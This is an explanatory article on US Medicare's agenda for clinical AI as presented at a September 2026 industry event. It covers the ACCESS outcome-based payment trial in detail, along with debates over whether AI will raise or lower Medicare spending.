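# The US Medicare agency's plan for AI in patient care, as presented at the Consumer Technology Association event of September 2026

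## What happened at the CTA event, and what does CMS want from AI?

On 9 September 2026 the Consumer Technology Association (CTA), a trade association of technology companies, held a one-day meeting in Washington on artificial intelligence (AI) in health care. Officials from two agencies of the federal Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) described their plans for AI. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the public insurance programme that covers most older Americans, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices and drugs companies may sell. Both agencies want more clinical AI, meaning AI that informs or carries out patient care rather than billing, scheduling or other office work.

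Some clinical AI is already in ordinary use. Thomas Keane, a physician and the government's national coordinator for health information technology, gave an example in June at HHS's online briefing *Accelerating the Adoption of Clinical AI* (2026). While he was reading brain scans at a Philadelphia hospital, software marked areas that might show a stroke. In under a minute he found a clot in a vessel one to two millimetres wide, and other doctors removed it using catheters. In that case a doctor looked at what the software had marked before anyone acted on it, whereas much of the argument in September was about systems that might act without that review.

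The meeting was invitation-only and took place at Georgetown University's Capitol Campus. The programme, CTA's *Health AI+ 2026*, had sessions on chatbots, wearable sensors and state policy, and one titled "Should AI Be Allowed to Practice Medicine?" Speakers came from Google, Microsoft, Samsung, the AI developer Anthropic, and the wearable health tracker makers Oura and WHOOP. The speaker list included no patient organisations or health insurers.

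CTA has an interest in the subject because its members make devices and software that Medicare might one day pay for. In slides on the FDA's website, CTA (2024) listed a policy brief on reimbursing health AI among the materials it was preparing for federal policymakers. The day before the September meeting, it held a briefing for Congress, *The Future of Health AI*, with a caucus of House members interested in digital health. So the officials were speaking to an audience that included many would-be vendors, and an official who wants companies to build for Medicare has reason to sound encouraging.

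### Stephanie Carlton and the four pillars

Stephanie Carlton, CMS's deputy administrator and first chief clinical AI officer, spoke for the agency. CMS had only recently created the AI post, according to Fierce Healthcare's *At CTA event, federal officials outline AI ambitions as clinicians debate risks*. Carlton has worked as a labour and delivery nurse, a Republican staff member on the Senate Finance Committee and a partner at the consultancy McKinsey. According to AcademyHealth, she was also acting administrator of CMS until the Senate confirmed Mehmet Oz as administrator.

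Less is public about the AI post itself. When Oz rearranged his senior staff in May 2026, Carlton stopped being chief of staff but remained deputy administrator, with clinical AI as part of her portfolio, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mehmet Oz Shuffles Leadership at Medicare and Medicaid Agency* (2026). CMS's leadership page, *Office of the Administrator*, gives her title and career but no duties, staff or budget for the AI job. CMS has a separate Office of Health Technology and Products under another deputy administrator, Amy Gleason. MedTech Dive reported that this office manages AI implementation and promotes the exchange of health data, so at least one part of the agenda Carlton set out falls partly to an office she does not lead.

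She divided that agenda into four pillars:

- CMS wants to build public trust in clinical AI, without which patients and clinicians will not use it.
- It wants more sharing of health data and better interoperability, the ability of different organisations' record systems to exchange and use the same patient data.
- It wants clearer pathways for getting AI products regulated and onto the market, and Carlton mentioned state pilot programmes as one way to try out the riskier uses.
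- It wants a framework for paying for AI, including some way to tell a medical service from what a cheap general-purpose app can already do.

The four pillars have a financial aim. Carlton said she hoped that by December 2028 technology would have shown a "massively deflationary impact on healthcare costs", with quality at least held constant. The test she had in mind is ACCESS, a ten-year Medicare trial that began in July 2026 and pays for technology-supported chronic care by results. She also called paying technology companies, and not only clinicians and hospitals, a "paradigm shift". Fierce Healthcare quotes her as saying that companies can already enter Medicare as providers through ACCESS, which was probably the most important point of the day for CTA's members.

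In March, Oz said that CMS had talked internally about an AI agent "for every beneficiary", according to Nextgov's *AI ‘nihilism’ is a barrier to better health care, CMS lead says* (2026). An agent is a system that takes actions as well as answering questions. This was only a discussion, not a programme. In November, after the CTA meeting, CMS issued a roadmap for clinical AI. *Billing for AI* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) counted the roadmap among the administration's most concrete steps yet towards insurance coverage of clinical AI.

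### Whom CMS covers and how it pays

Medicare is federal insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over, and also covers some younger people with disabilities. It had 70.3 million members in April 2026, according to CMS data reproduced in ACA Signups' *CMS posts April 2026 Medicare data; 70.3 million total*. Of these, 34.3 million were in Original Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. The other 36.0 million, or 51%, were in Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer a set amount for each member and the insurer pays for the care. Medicare Advantage's share is often given as 55%, the figure in KFF's *Medicare Advantage in 2026*. That figure is higher because KFF, a health policy research organisation, leaves out people who have only one of Medicare's two main parts (hospital and medical coverage) and so cannot join a private plan.

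Medicaid covers people with low incomes. The states run it under CMS oversight and share the cost with the federal government. Official figures republished by ACA Signups show that it had 65.7 million members in July 2026, or 72.9 million with the Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP), a related scheme for children whose families earn slightly too much for Medicaid. On its AI website, CMS says that Medicare, Medicaid and CHIP together cover more than 150 million people. The 2026 counts add up to about 143 million, and fewer if people with both Medicare and Medicaid are counted only once, so CMS's figure looks out of date. The total is still well over a third of the population.

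Officials say they are interested in AI because of Medicare's cost. At the June briefing, Mark Atalla, a deputy to Keane, put Medicare's 2025 spending at about $1.2 trillion for 69 million people. CMS projects $2.1 trillion for 78 million people by 2032. Spending per person would rise from roughly $17,000 to $27,000, and this increase, rather than the larger number of members, accounts for most of the projected growth.

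Original Medicare pays mostly by fee-for-service. After seeing a patient, a doctor sends in a claim that lists each service under a code. Each code has a price, and Medicare pays its share of that price. Hospitals get one sum for each inpatient stay, but that is still payment for a service. A clinic that does more earns more, whether or not its patients get better. This system suits AI badly because a clinic has to find other money for a program that has no code of its own, and it loses income if the program works so well that patients need fewer visits.

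HHS made its own case against fee-for-service in December 2025, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the government's daily journal. It said that coverage decisions are slow, that paying for new inventions rarely lowers total spending, and that fraud and waste can create "massive spending bubbles" around particular products. HHS argued that an insurer carrying the financial risk for a person's long-term health would have its own reasons to look for whatever works best for the money. The department began that argument with the word "hypothetically" and offered no figures for it. The argument also depends heavily on the risk being long-term, because an insurer whose members may leave next year has less reason to pay now to prevent a heart attack in ten years.

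Different agencies decide whether a medical product can be sold and whether Medicare will pay for it. Software meant to diagnose or treat disease generally counts as a medical device, and many such products need FDA authorisation before they can be sold. The FDA looks at whether the device is safe and effective for its stated use. Some health software falls outside the legal definition of a device, so the FDA does not review it. CMS decides whether Medicare will pay, and the general legal test is whether the item or service is "reasonable and necessary" for a patient's care. FDA authorisation does not guarantee that payment. Hospitals can buy a product from their own budgets, but many won't without Medicare's money, which gives CMS considerable influence over a technology it doesn't regulate.

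CMS can also test new ways of paying for care through its Innovation Center, which can waive some Medicare payment rules during a test. If a test shows that the new method saves money without harming quality, or improves quality without raising spending, HHS can extend it nationwide without a new law. ACCESS is one of these tests. Barr (2026), in *VBC Risk Is Outpacing Provider Readiness, CMS Must Act*, counts it among several that CMS has announced since July 2025, and he thinks the agency is moving too fast. A growing number of the tests make clinics and hospitals bear losses when results are poor, and he argues that many lack the data systems to measure their results properly. His criticism is about payment by results in general, but it also applies to clinical AI, because a clinic that can't measure its patients' health can't show that a new tool improved it.

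### Where the agenda came from

The CTA speech drew on about nine months of work across HHS. On 4 December 2025 the department released its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy*, which HHS (2025) called a first step, aimed mainly at internal operations, in the press release. The strategy covers governance, shared computing, staff training, research and, last, the delivery of care. HHS counted 271 active or planned uses of AI within the department in the 2024 fiscal year and expected about 70% more the year after. The short part on patient care is cautious, presenting AI as a supporting tool to "augment clinicians" while leaving the human side of care intact.

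In the request for public comment that followed on 23 December, HHS went further and asked how it could use regulation, reimbursement, and research and development to speed up the use of AI in clinical care. Its ten questions included what stood in the way of adoption, which payment rules to change, where AI tools had met expectations or fallen short, and who inside a hospital decides to buy them. Two of the questions dealt with AI that is not a medical device, and asked how to evaluate it and what new legal problems it raises, including liability.

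In the notice, HHS largely assumed that all this was desirable. It described the approach it wanted as "forward-leaning" and "industry-supportive", and its question about what worried patients and caregivers was the ninth of ten. People had until 23 February 2026 to reply, and the Federal Register page shows 7,330 comments.

At the June briefing, Arman Sharma, HHS's deputy chief AI officer, named three things that people had asked for. GovCIO Media's *HHS Identifies Three Priorities for Clinical AI Adoption* reported them as the department's priorities.

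The first was coordination. Companies and hospitals deal with several agencies at once and want consistent answers from them, and they want to know whom to approach about what. The second was help with implementation. Sharma said that even ideal regulation and payment would leave a gap, because a clinic has to rearrange its work around a new tool and decide who is responsible for it. Small practices and large academic hospitals both have to manage this. The third was evaluation. Patients and clinicians look to the government for a signal about which products are good, and Sharma conceded that "good" still needs a measurable definition for clinical AI.

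These requests are sensible, but it is hard to know how much weight to give them, because Sharma did not say how many commenters made each one or separate what vendors wanted from what doctors or patients wanted. People who have already decided to build or buy AI are likely to ask for coordination and implementation help, but the request for evaluation standards could have come from either a doctor who distrusts these products or a company confident in its own.

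At the briefing, some in the department also went further than the cautious wording of December. Haider Warraich, a cardiologist at ARPA-H, the HHS agency that funds high-risk medical research, described ADVOCATE, a programme that will pay teams to build an AI agent for people with heart failure. The agent is meant to do whatever a clinician could do over the phone, including diagnosing patients and prescribing or changing their medicines. The plan includes a second system to help people oversee the agent, and randomised trials in working hospitals. Atalla cited a study in which an AI coach for people with prediabetes did no worse than a human one. The result is encouraging for coaching but gives little support to his larger expectation that AI will lower the cost of care, because an AI coach that matches a human one would still add to spending if Medicare paid for both.

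The June briefing did not cover payment. Keane said at the start that the officials would discuss regulation and research that day, and CMS was not among the agencies that presented. Carlton's September speech partly filled that gap by making payment one of the four pillars, though much of what she said about it consisted of questions CMS was still working through. The FDA was at a similar stage. In August it had published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, and Rick Abramson, who directs its Digital Health Center of Excellence, came to the CTA meeting looking for criticism of it.

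### The dispute among the other speakers

The sharpest exchanges of the day were between people outside the federal government. John Whyte, a physician, is chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US physicians. Jesse Ehrenfeld, also a physician, is a former AMA president and now global chief medical officer of Aidoc, which sells AI for medical imaging. Marc Paradis runs a consulting firm, SIYOM, and Laura Adams is a senior adviser at the National Academy of Medicine, which advises the country on health policy.

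They disagreed about whether AI must meet the same standard of evidence as any other treatment before it is used on patients, and whether the debate should be about what AI can do today or what it may do in a few years. They also disagreed about whether a clinician must always review an AI system's decisions before they reach the patient, or whether that review isn't worthwhile in some kinds of care.

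## How does ACCESS pay companies for patients' results?

Under ACCESS, Medicare pays an organisation a fixed yearly sum to manage a patient's chronic condition. It withholds half until the year is over, and pays that half in full only if enough of the organisation's patients have met their health targets. CMS calls this an outcome-aligned payment. The trial is voluntary, covers the whole country and runs until June 2036. CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* sets out the basic rules. CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* replaced some of them in February 2026 and added prices and targets that apply until the end of 2027.

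### Who can take part

To join ACCESS, a technology company must enrol in Medicare Part B, which covers doctors' services and outpatient care, as an organisation that can bill for physicians' work. Every practitioner who treats its patients or supervises their treatment must also enrol in Medicare and work within the limits of a state licence. CMS excludes laboratories and suppliers of medical equipment. So when Stephanie Carlton told the CTA audience that companies could enter Medicare as providers, she was describing companies that run a medical practice or are willing to set one up.

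Each organisation in the trial, which CMS calls a participant, must name a physician as its clinical director (the application rules use the title "Medical Director"). The director helps write the participant's clinical policies and its patient safety plan, which must cover what happens when a patient gets worse. The director also checks the outcome data and is accountable for the quality of care. The director can be an employee or a contractor. The duties CMS lists include no minimum hours and no limit on the number of patients per clinician, so the rule leaves open how much of the care doctors provide.

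By 20 April 2026 CMS had accepted more than 150 organisations, according to PALTmed (2026), an association of clinicians in long-term care. Most of them had never served Medicare patients. CMS moved the first application deadline from 1 April to 15 May so that more organisations could join in time for the July start. There were nearly 200 at launch, according to O'Reilly's article for the American Medical Association, *CMS ACCESS Model launches in July*. They included the mental health company Headspace, the weight-loss companies Noom and Weight Watchers, and Withings, which makes connected scales and blood pressure monitors.

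### How a patient joins, and what happens during the year

Only people in Original Medicare can join, which leaves out the half of Medicare's members who have private plans. Patients can sign up directly with a participant or be referred by their doctor. CMS lists the participants in an online directory, and in November it was also sending letters about ACCESS to people with Medicare, according to *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (2026), a notice from the community pharmacists' association NCPA.

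Before enrolling anyone, the participant checks the person's coverage through a CMS data system, which also assigns about one applicant in ten to a control group that can't join for 12 months. The participant then confirms the diagnosis by its own assessment, a referral or the patient's records. It must get the patient's consent, spoken or written, and make clear that joining is voluntary. Patients can leave or switch to another participant after 90 days. They keep all their other Medicare benefits and can still see any doctor they like.

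High blood pressure has a special rule because some people's pressure rises only when it is measured in a clinic. A participant may start treating a patient who reports having the condition. If home readings then show normal pressure, and the patient takes no medicine for it and has no other qualifying condition, the patient has to leave the programme. The participant can keep up to two months of payments if it sends CMS those readings; otherwise, CMS takes back all the payments.

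The participant has 60 days from enrolment to send CMS baseline measurements, the starting values against which CMS will judge the results. If it misses that deadline, CMS removes the patient, and the participant must re-enrol them before providing any care under the trial. Blood pressure, weight and questionnaire scores must be no more than 15 days old when CMS receives them, but some blood tests can be up to two years old. Patients may report their own weight and answer questionnaires about pain or mood, but they may not simply report a blood pressure figure. CMS says it allowed for the cost of a connected cuff when it set its rates.

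After that, the participant reports certain measurements every quarter, 70 to 110 days after the previous report. CMS doesn't use these quarterly values to decide payment, but late reports can count against the participant. The participant also submits a monthly claim, attesting each time that it is still actively caring for the patient. Periodic check-ins can qualify as active care if they suit the patient's condition, and CMS doesn't prescribe any particular kind of appointment.

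The care period lasts 12 months, and final measurements are due within 60 days of its end. A participant can submit them as early as 90 days before the period ends for heart and metabolic conditions, and 180 days before for pain, depression and anxiety. If the patient gets worse afterwards, the success still counts. The original rules required results from the end of the year, even for patients who met their targets sooner, to make sure that the improvement lasted. Now a participant can secure a success for a patient with depression about six months into treatment, but it has to keep providing care and reporting to collect the remaining monthly payments.

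### The patient's own doctor

ACCESS is supposed to add to ordinary medical care, so the participant has to keep the patient's regular doctor informed. If the patient agrees, it sends the doctor a care plan within 10 days of starting and a summary within 30 days of finishing. It also sends an update if it refers the patient to someone else because it can't meet their needs. By July 2027 every participant must also connect to a network where doctors can look up the patient's data, according to CMS's *ACCESS for Primary Care Providers and Referring Clinicians*.

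Doctors can bill Medicare about $30 for each review of these updates. They can claim this co-management payment once every four months for each patient in each track. The first payment is about $10 higher if the doctor helped the patient get started, according to CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*, which brings the yearly maximum to roughly $100. The doctor has to write a short note on the assessment and any action taken, such as a change of medicine. The patient pays nothing towards it, and the doctor doesn't have to join ACCESS. Unlike the participant's fee, the payment doesn't depend on whether the patient's health improves.

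Many doctors belong to accountable care organisations, groups of doctors and hospitals that share in the savings when Medicare spends less than expected on their patients. CMS expects ACCESS payments not to affect the calculation of those savings in 2026 and 2027, but it will include them from 2028. A group that refers patients to ACCESS will then want the referral to save at least as much as it costs.

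### Where AI comes in

None of these steps requires AI. On the application form, CMS asks how an organisation uses technology to deliver care and tells it to enter "N/A" if it neither uses any nor plans to. A clinic that relied on nurses and telephone calls could take part on the same terms as a software company. ACCESS does not pay separately for AI. Payment depends on patients' blood pressure readings, blood tests and questionnaire scores, regardless of whether people or software helped to improve them.

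Companies can still use AI at almost every stage. CMS describes two broad kinds of care, one led by clinicians with help from technology and the other delivered by software under a clinician's oversight. In one of its examples, AI guides patients' exercises for joint and muscle pain, and a licensed physical therapist oversees them. AI might also take notes during appointments, identify the patients at highest risk or support a clinician's decisions. *Improving ACCESS to Technology-Supported Care with Outcome-Aligned Payments* (Sutton and Shiff, 2025) mentions AI diagnostics that could find people who might benefit from the programme. Abe Sutton directs the CMS Innovation Center, and Jacob Shiff is its chief AI and technology officer.

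Under ACCESS, an AI program doesn't need its own billing code. A participant gets the same sum whatever tools it uses, so it keeps any money it saves by using software instead of staff time. Software that counts as a medical device still needs the usual FDA authorisation, unless the FDA has agreed not to enforce that requirement, as it can under a pilot called TEMPO.

### What Medicare pays for, and the targets

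CMS began with four groups of conditions, which it calls tracks. A participant must treat all of a patient's conditions within a track, and it gets one payment for the whole track. The amounts below are the yearly maximums per patient and include the patient's 20% share, which a participant may waive if it does so for everyone.

| Track | Who qualifies | First year | Follow-on year | Main targets |
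|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early cardio-kidney-metabolic | High blood pressure, or at least two of: abnormal cholesterol, excess weight, prediabetes | $360 | $180 | Systolic pressure below 130 or down by 15; body mass index below 30 without a weight gain of more than 5%, or weight down by 5%; for abnormal cholesterol, LDL below 100 or down by 30; for prediabetes, HbA1c below 6.5% |
| Cardio-kidney-metabolic | Diabetes, moderate chronic kidney disease, or disease caused by clogged arteries | $420 | $210 | The same for pressure and weight; for diabetes, HbA1c below 7.5% or down by one percentage point; LDL below 100 (below 70 with artery disease) or down by 30 |
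| Musculoskeletal | Joint, bone or muscle pain lasting more than three months | $180 | None before April 2027 | A set improvement on a questionnaire about pain and function, such as 8 points out of 100 for lower back pain; pain rating no more than 2 points worse |
| Behavioural health | Depression or anxiety | $180 | $90 | Depression score down by 5 points and anxiety score down by 4; a score that starts below 10 must stay there |

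Systolic pressure is the higher of the two numbers in a blood pressure reading, measured in millimetres of mercury. LDL is the cholesterol that builds up in arteries, and HbA1c reflects average blood sugar over the past few months. The follow-on rate applies to patients the participant has already treated in that track within the past two years, or whose measurements are all on target at the start. CMS pays less for these patients because it expects their care to take less work.

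A patient can meet most targets either by reaching a fixed level, which CMS calls control, or by improving by a minimum amount from the starting point. In CMS's example, a patient whose systolic blood pressure starts at 160 meets the target if it falls to 145 by the end of the year, although the medical goal is still to get below 130. CMS had earlier illustrated the rule with a fall of 10, so the final version is somewhat stricter. In the slides for CMS's *Financial Structure and Clinical Performance Webinar* (2026), a patient who starts at 152 needs to reach 137, one who starts at 140 needs to get below 130, and one who starts at 126 needs to stay below 130.

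CMS lets participants succeed through improvement so that they have less reason to avoid very sick patients, who might never reach the fixed level within a year. Some patients are still much easier to succeed with than others. A patient whose blood pressure starts at 132 needs a fall of only 3 points, well within normal day-to-day variation, but brings in the same $360 as one who starts at 160 and needs a fall of 15. The application rules also make an exception to the lower rate in the two cardio-kidney-metabolic tracks. If another clinician refers a patient for the condition, the participant gets the full first-year amount even when all the patient's measurements are already on target, and then only has to keep them there.

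Starting in winter 2028, CMS plans to publish each participant's results, adjusted for how sick its patients were. The adjustment should make it harder for participants to look good by choosing easy cases, but it won't change what they are paid.

### A worked example with 1,000 patients

Suppose a participant enrols 1,000 people in the early cardio-kidney-metabolic track, all in their first year. The allowed amount is $360 per person, or $360,000 in total. Medicare's 80% share is $288,000, and the patients owe the other $72,000, or $6 a month each. Many participants may waive the patients' share to attract people, in which case they go without that money.

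Medicare pays its share at $24 per patient per month, but stops once it has paid half of the year's total. After six months the participant has received $144,000. For the rest of the year, the participant keeps treating patients and submitting claims while CMS withholds the other $144,000. CMS settles the payments twice a year, each time for all patients whose 12 months ended in the previous half-year. A company that enrolled patients on the first day, 5 July 2026, would have until early September 2027 to submit their final measurements, so it has to finance at least half a year of care from other funds.

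What happens to the withheld half depends on the share of patients who met all their targets. CMS compares that share with the outcome attainment threshold, which is 50% until the end of 2027 and CMS expects to raise in later years. A participant that reaches the threshold gets everything. For one that falls short, the formula in the CMS application rules is:

reduction = 1 − (share of patients who met all targets ÷ 50%)

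If 400 of the 1,000 patients succeed, the reduction is 1 − (40 ÷ 50), or 20%. It applies to the whole yearly amount, not just the withheld half, so the participant loses $57,600 of its $288,000. That loss is 40% of the money CMS withheld. The reduction can't be more than half the yearly amount, so the participant always keeps what it received during the year.

| Patients who met all targets | Reduction | Released after the year | Medicare's total payment |
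|---|---|---|---|
| 500 or more | 0% | $144,000 | $288,000 |
| 400 | 20% | $86,400 | $230,400 |
| 300 | 40% | $28,800 | $172,800 |
| 250 or fewer | 50% | $0 | $144,000 |

Between 250 and 500 successes, each additional successful patient is worth $576 to the participant, twice Medicare's yearly payment for one person. Above 500, another success adds nothing. A participant that expects to pass 500 comfortably therefore has no direct financial reason to keep working on its hardest cases, though its results are published and the threshold could rise later. Below 250, further failures don't reduce the payment, but CMS can expel participants that do badly enough.

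### When patients get similar care elsewhere

CMS also wants to avoid paying twice for the same service. For each track, it lists services that could substitute for what the participant is supposed to provide. The list for the cardio-kidney-metabolic tracks includes the first visit with a dietitian and the set-up of a remote monitoring device, and the list for musculoskeletal pain includes a new physical therapy evaluation. Patients can still get these services from other providers, and Medicare pays those providers as usual. But if more than 10% of a participant's patients do so for a condition in the track, the participant loses money under what CMS calls the substitute spend adjustment.

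The calculation works like the one for health targets, with a threshold of 90%. If 800 of the 1,000 patients received none of the listed services elsewhere, the reduction is 1 − (80 ÷ 90), or about 11%. That reduces the $288,000 by $32,000, to $256,000. A participant can lose at most 25% this way, or $72,000. CMS applies only the larger of the two reductions, so a participant with 400 successes and 800 patients who received none of the listed services elsewhere would lose 20%, rather than the combined 31%.

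The rule makes sense as a protection for Medicare, but participants only partly control what it measures. A patient's regular doctor may order a dietitian consultation without knowing what the participant already offers. Participants can request Medicare claims data on their patients, but the data will show such services only after someone has billed for them. The 10% allowance, and a list that mostly covers the start of new treatment, should prevent much of this problem.

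### How hard is the 50% threshold?

The 50% threshold is harder to meet than it sounds, because a patient who meets three targets but misses a fourth counts as a failure. A patient who lacks a required measurement at the end also counts as a failure.

Suppose 80% of patients meet each of three targets, and meeting one target makes a patient no more likely to meet another. The share who meet all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, just above the 50% threshold. With four targets, the share would fall to about 41%, and Medicare would pay roughly $236,000 instead of $288,000 in the example above. To reach 50% with four targets, a participant would need about 84% of its patients to meet each one.

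The targets aren't independent. Losing weight tends to lower blood pressure and blood sugar, and a patient who takes one medicine reliably will probably take the others. If the same 80% of patients met every target, the joint rate would be 80% however many targets there were, so the true rate is probably between the two extremes. Patients in this track also face different numbers of targets. Blood pressure and weight apply to everyone, cholesterol only to those with abnormal cholesterol, and blood sugar only to those with prediabetes. Some targets are easy for some people. A slim patient with high blood pressure can meet the weight target by not gaining more than 5%, and a patient with prediabetes can meet the blood sugar target by not crossing the usual threshold for diabetes.

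Dropouts also make the threshold harder to meet. CMS leaves out patients who move outside the area where the participant is licensed or who lose their eligibility, for example by joining a private plan, but it counts those who quit or stop responding as failures. If 200 of the 1,000 patients quit or stop responding, the participant needs 500 successes among the remaining 800, or 62.5%. Apps often lose users within months, so keeping patients engaged may matter as much to a participant's income as the quality of its treatment. CMS says it chose 50% partly to allow for dropouts.

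### New conditions and other insurers

On 15 September 2026, six days after the CTA meeting, CMS announced four more tracks. *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* (Vaidya, 2026) lists them as heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung condition that makes breathing difficult), substance use disorder and tobacco cessation. They start on 1 April 2027, when CMS will also add a follow-on period for musculoskeletal pain. CMS had originally left that period out because it expected participants to resolve the pain within a year.

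CMS made this announcement about ten weeks after the trial began, before any patient had completed a full year, so it can't have based the expansion on evidence that ACCESS works. The expansion may also test the payment method on harder cases. High blood pressure and high cholesterol change slowly, and a participant can manage them with tests, medicines and reminders. Someone with heart failure, however, can need urgent hospital care within days.

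CMS would like other insurers to pay in the same way, and officials were looking at this when they announced the new tracks, Landi (2026) reported in *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions*. Any insurer can use the ACCESS billing codes, and CMS offers a template contract, computer code for calculating the reductions and a shared system for reporting results. Private Medicare plans can make similar deals with the organisations that treat their members. On its page for doctors, CMS says that some Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and commercial plans already have programmes aligned with ACCESS, but it doesn't name any. If many insurers joined, a company could spread the cost of its software and staff over far more patients, which would make it easier to cover its costs at the Medicare rates.

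### Are the rates too low?

The payment amounts CMS published in February drew new scrutiny from organisations that were thinking of joining, according to ICD10monitor's *More Details on CMS ACCESS Model Emerge as Implementation Looms*. The figures help explain the complaint that the amounts are too low. For someone with depression, Medicare pays $12 a month and withholds half of the year's total. The participant has to pay for clinicians, a director, software, data connections and finding patients out of that money. If its results are poor enough, it ends up with $72 from Medicare for a year of treatment. The patient's regular doctor could earn more, up to about $100, for reading the participant's updates.

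The participant also can't make up the difference with other Medicare work for the same patient, because neither it nor any affiliated company may bill Medicare fee-for-service for that person during the care period. A 5% ownership stake is enough to count as an affiliation. A new digital company loses little under this rule, since it has no other Medicare business. An existing medical practice would have to give up its usual Medicare fees for every patient it enrolled, and most practices will probably prefer to refer patients elsewhere and bill for co-management.

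CMS points out that the payment doesn't have to cover medicines, laboratory tests, scans or most equipment, which other organisations bill to Medicare separately. This also means that a participant can meet its targets by prescribing more drugs at someone else's expense, though CMS says it will watch for overtreatment. CMS also argues that technology makes additional care cheap to deliver. Because a reminder or an automated coaching session costs almost nothing to repeat, a flat fee prevents companies from running up enormous bills with little effort, as they could if Medicare paid for each one.

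Medicare also has a legal reason to hold down the rates, because ACCESS has to pass the Innovation Center's test on cost and quality before it can become permanent. ACCESS would have to offset any increase in the rates with equal savings elsewhere.

The argument about cheap technology matters most, but CMS offers little evidence for it. CMS says it set the rates to match the resources participants should need, but it didn't publish a breakdown of those costs with the rates. Its application rules cite a newsletter from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, as the source for the claim that AI makes payment by results more practical. The argument also covers only the cost of treating one more patient. A company has fixed costs too, and $288,000 from 1,000 patients would pay for only a small team. With 100,000 patients, the same rate would bring in $28.8 million,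 and the software would cost little more to run. The cost of human work would still rise with the number of patients, because each half-hour call takes up the same amount of a nurse's time.

The rates are therefore probably workable for a large company that automates most of its care, and too low for one that relies on regular conversations with clinicians. CMS doesn't require AI, but paying $12 to $28 a month gives participants a strong reason to use it, or at least to minimize staff time. The rates don't show whether patients with depression or chronic pain do as well under that kind of care.

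Nearly 200 organisations joined after seeing the amounts, which is some evidence that companies can work at these prices. The evidence is limited because joining commits a company to very little. A participant can enrol few patients, accept losses for a while to gain a place in Medicare, or leave with 180 days' notice. A better test will come in the second half of 2027, when the first participants learn how much of the withheld money they have earned and have to decide whether to keep their patients on at half the price.

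## Can ACCESS show that AI improves health and lowers costs?

Stephanie Carlton hoped that technology would prove "massively deflationary" by December 2028. But her boss, Mehmet Oz, said on 23 September, two weeks after the CTA meeting, that "short term, AI is going to be inflationary" because it would "turbocharge" medical billing. He thought the long-term savings would be worth it, Hughes (2026) reported in *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*. Oz was speaking in Orlando at a conference held by Oracle, which sells software to hospitals. Oracle (2026) announced new AI tools for billing there the same day.

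### How AI can raise spending before it lowers it

Under fee-for-service, doctors earn more for a complicated visit than a simple one, and their notes have to justify the higher fee. Overworked doctors used to write very short notes and collect the fee for a simple visit even when the case was harder, according to a Futurism article about AI scribes. These programs listen to an appointment and draft the notes, so the same visit produces a fuller record and can bring in a higher fee for the same care.

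Doctors using AI tools produced about 6% more billable work each week, according to an opinion article in Chief Healthcare Executive (2026). The article argues that in many cases the fuller notes simply describe patients more accurately. The consultancy PwC expects medical costs in employers' health plans to rise by 9% in 2027 and names AI documentation software as one of the largest causes, according to Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026).

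Some of the extra billing looks harder to defend. Fortune (2026) described an analysis by the insurer group BCBS of a diagnosis that doctors commonly treat with blood transfusions. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of maternity admissions in which hospitals recorded this diagnosis rose from 4% to 12.3%, while the number of transfusions barely changed. Auditors checked the hospital system with the steepest rise and found that fewer than 20% of the cases met the clinical criteria. BCBS estimated that more intensive coding cost $22 million over three years at the hospitals it studied.

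This evidence comes mostly from private insurance, and insurers have an interest in blaming hospitals for higher premiums. The change in maternity coding coincided with the spread of AI billing tools, but that doesn't prove the tools caused it. Fortune also reported that labour and supplies still add more to costs than AI does. However, Original Medicare also pays more for complicated cases, so Oz's warning is plausible there too.

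Oz and Carlton could both be right, because they were talking about different ways of paying. Oz meant AI added to the current billing system, where better documentation brings in more money. Carlton was thinking of ACCESS, where the participant gets a fixed sum and can't raise it by writing better notes. The Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates digital health products, argues that unless payment changes, AI will just make an expensive system "more efficient at being expensive".

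By 2028, any savings from ACCESS will probably be smaller than any added spending from AI-assisted billing. Medicare spends about $17,000 per person a year, so if ACCESS enrolled a million people and cut total spending on them by 5%, it would save roughly $850 million a year, or 0.07% of Medicare's $1.2 trillion. If AI-assisted billing raised spending across Medicare by 1%, it would add $12 billion. So even a very successful ACCESS could show large savings only among its own patients by December 2028, while AI could still be making Medicare's total spending rise faster.

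### How CMS will evaluate ACCESS

CMS plans to test whether ACCESS works by comparing the people it admits with a control group, the one in ten applicants it randomly turns away for 12 months. Participating organizations must warn people that they could be turned away before checking their Medicare coverage, which is when CMS assigns them to a group.

Independent evaluators will then compare the two groups' health, spending, use of services and quality of care, using Medicare claims, surveys and other data. CMS may change the nine-to-one ratio in later years or drop the control group, depending on how many people enrol and how well the evaluators can detect an effect.

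Random assignment deals with the serious problem of self-selection. People who sign up for a health programme are probably more motivated than people who don't, and many would have done better anyway. If evaluators compared ACCESS patients with everyone else in Medicare, they would credit the programme with that difference. In this evaluation, everyone in both groups has tried to join. The result will still apply only to the kind of people who sign up, which may not include those who dislike apps or lack reliable internet.

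CMS assigns people to groups before the participant confirms the diagnosis or takes any baseline measurements, so the control group will include some people who would never have qualified. To keep the benefit of randomising, the evaluators need to compare everyone assigned to each group, including those who never started treatment. They also need health data on the control group. Participants have to send CMS blood pressure readings for their own patients, but nobody has to do this for the control group, and insurance claims usually show that a visit took place without giving the reading. The evaluation may therefore produce stronger evidence on spending than on the health measures that participants are paid for.

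Measuring spending is difficult too, because the savings required are small compared with the normal variation in spending between patients. In the early cardio-kidney-metabolic track, Medicare can pay a participant $288 for a patient's first year and the patient's doctor about $100 for co-management. For ACCESS to break even, Medicare has to save about $388 elsewhere on that patient, and more if the participant orders extra drugs or tests. One patient may cost Medicare a few hundred dollars in a year, while another who has a long hospital stay may cost $100,000.

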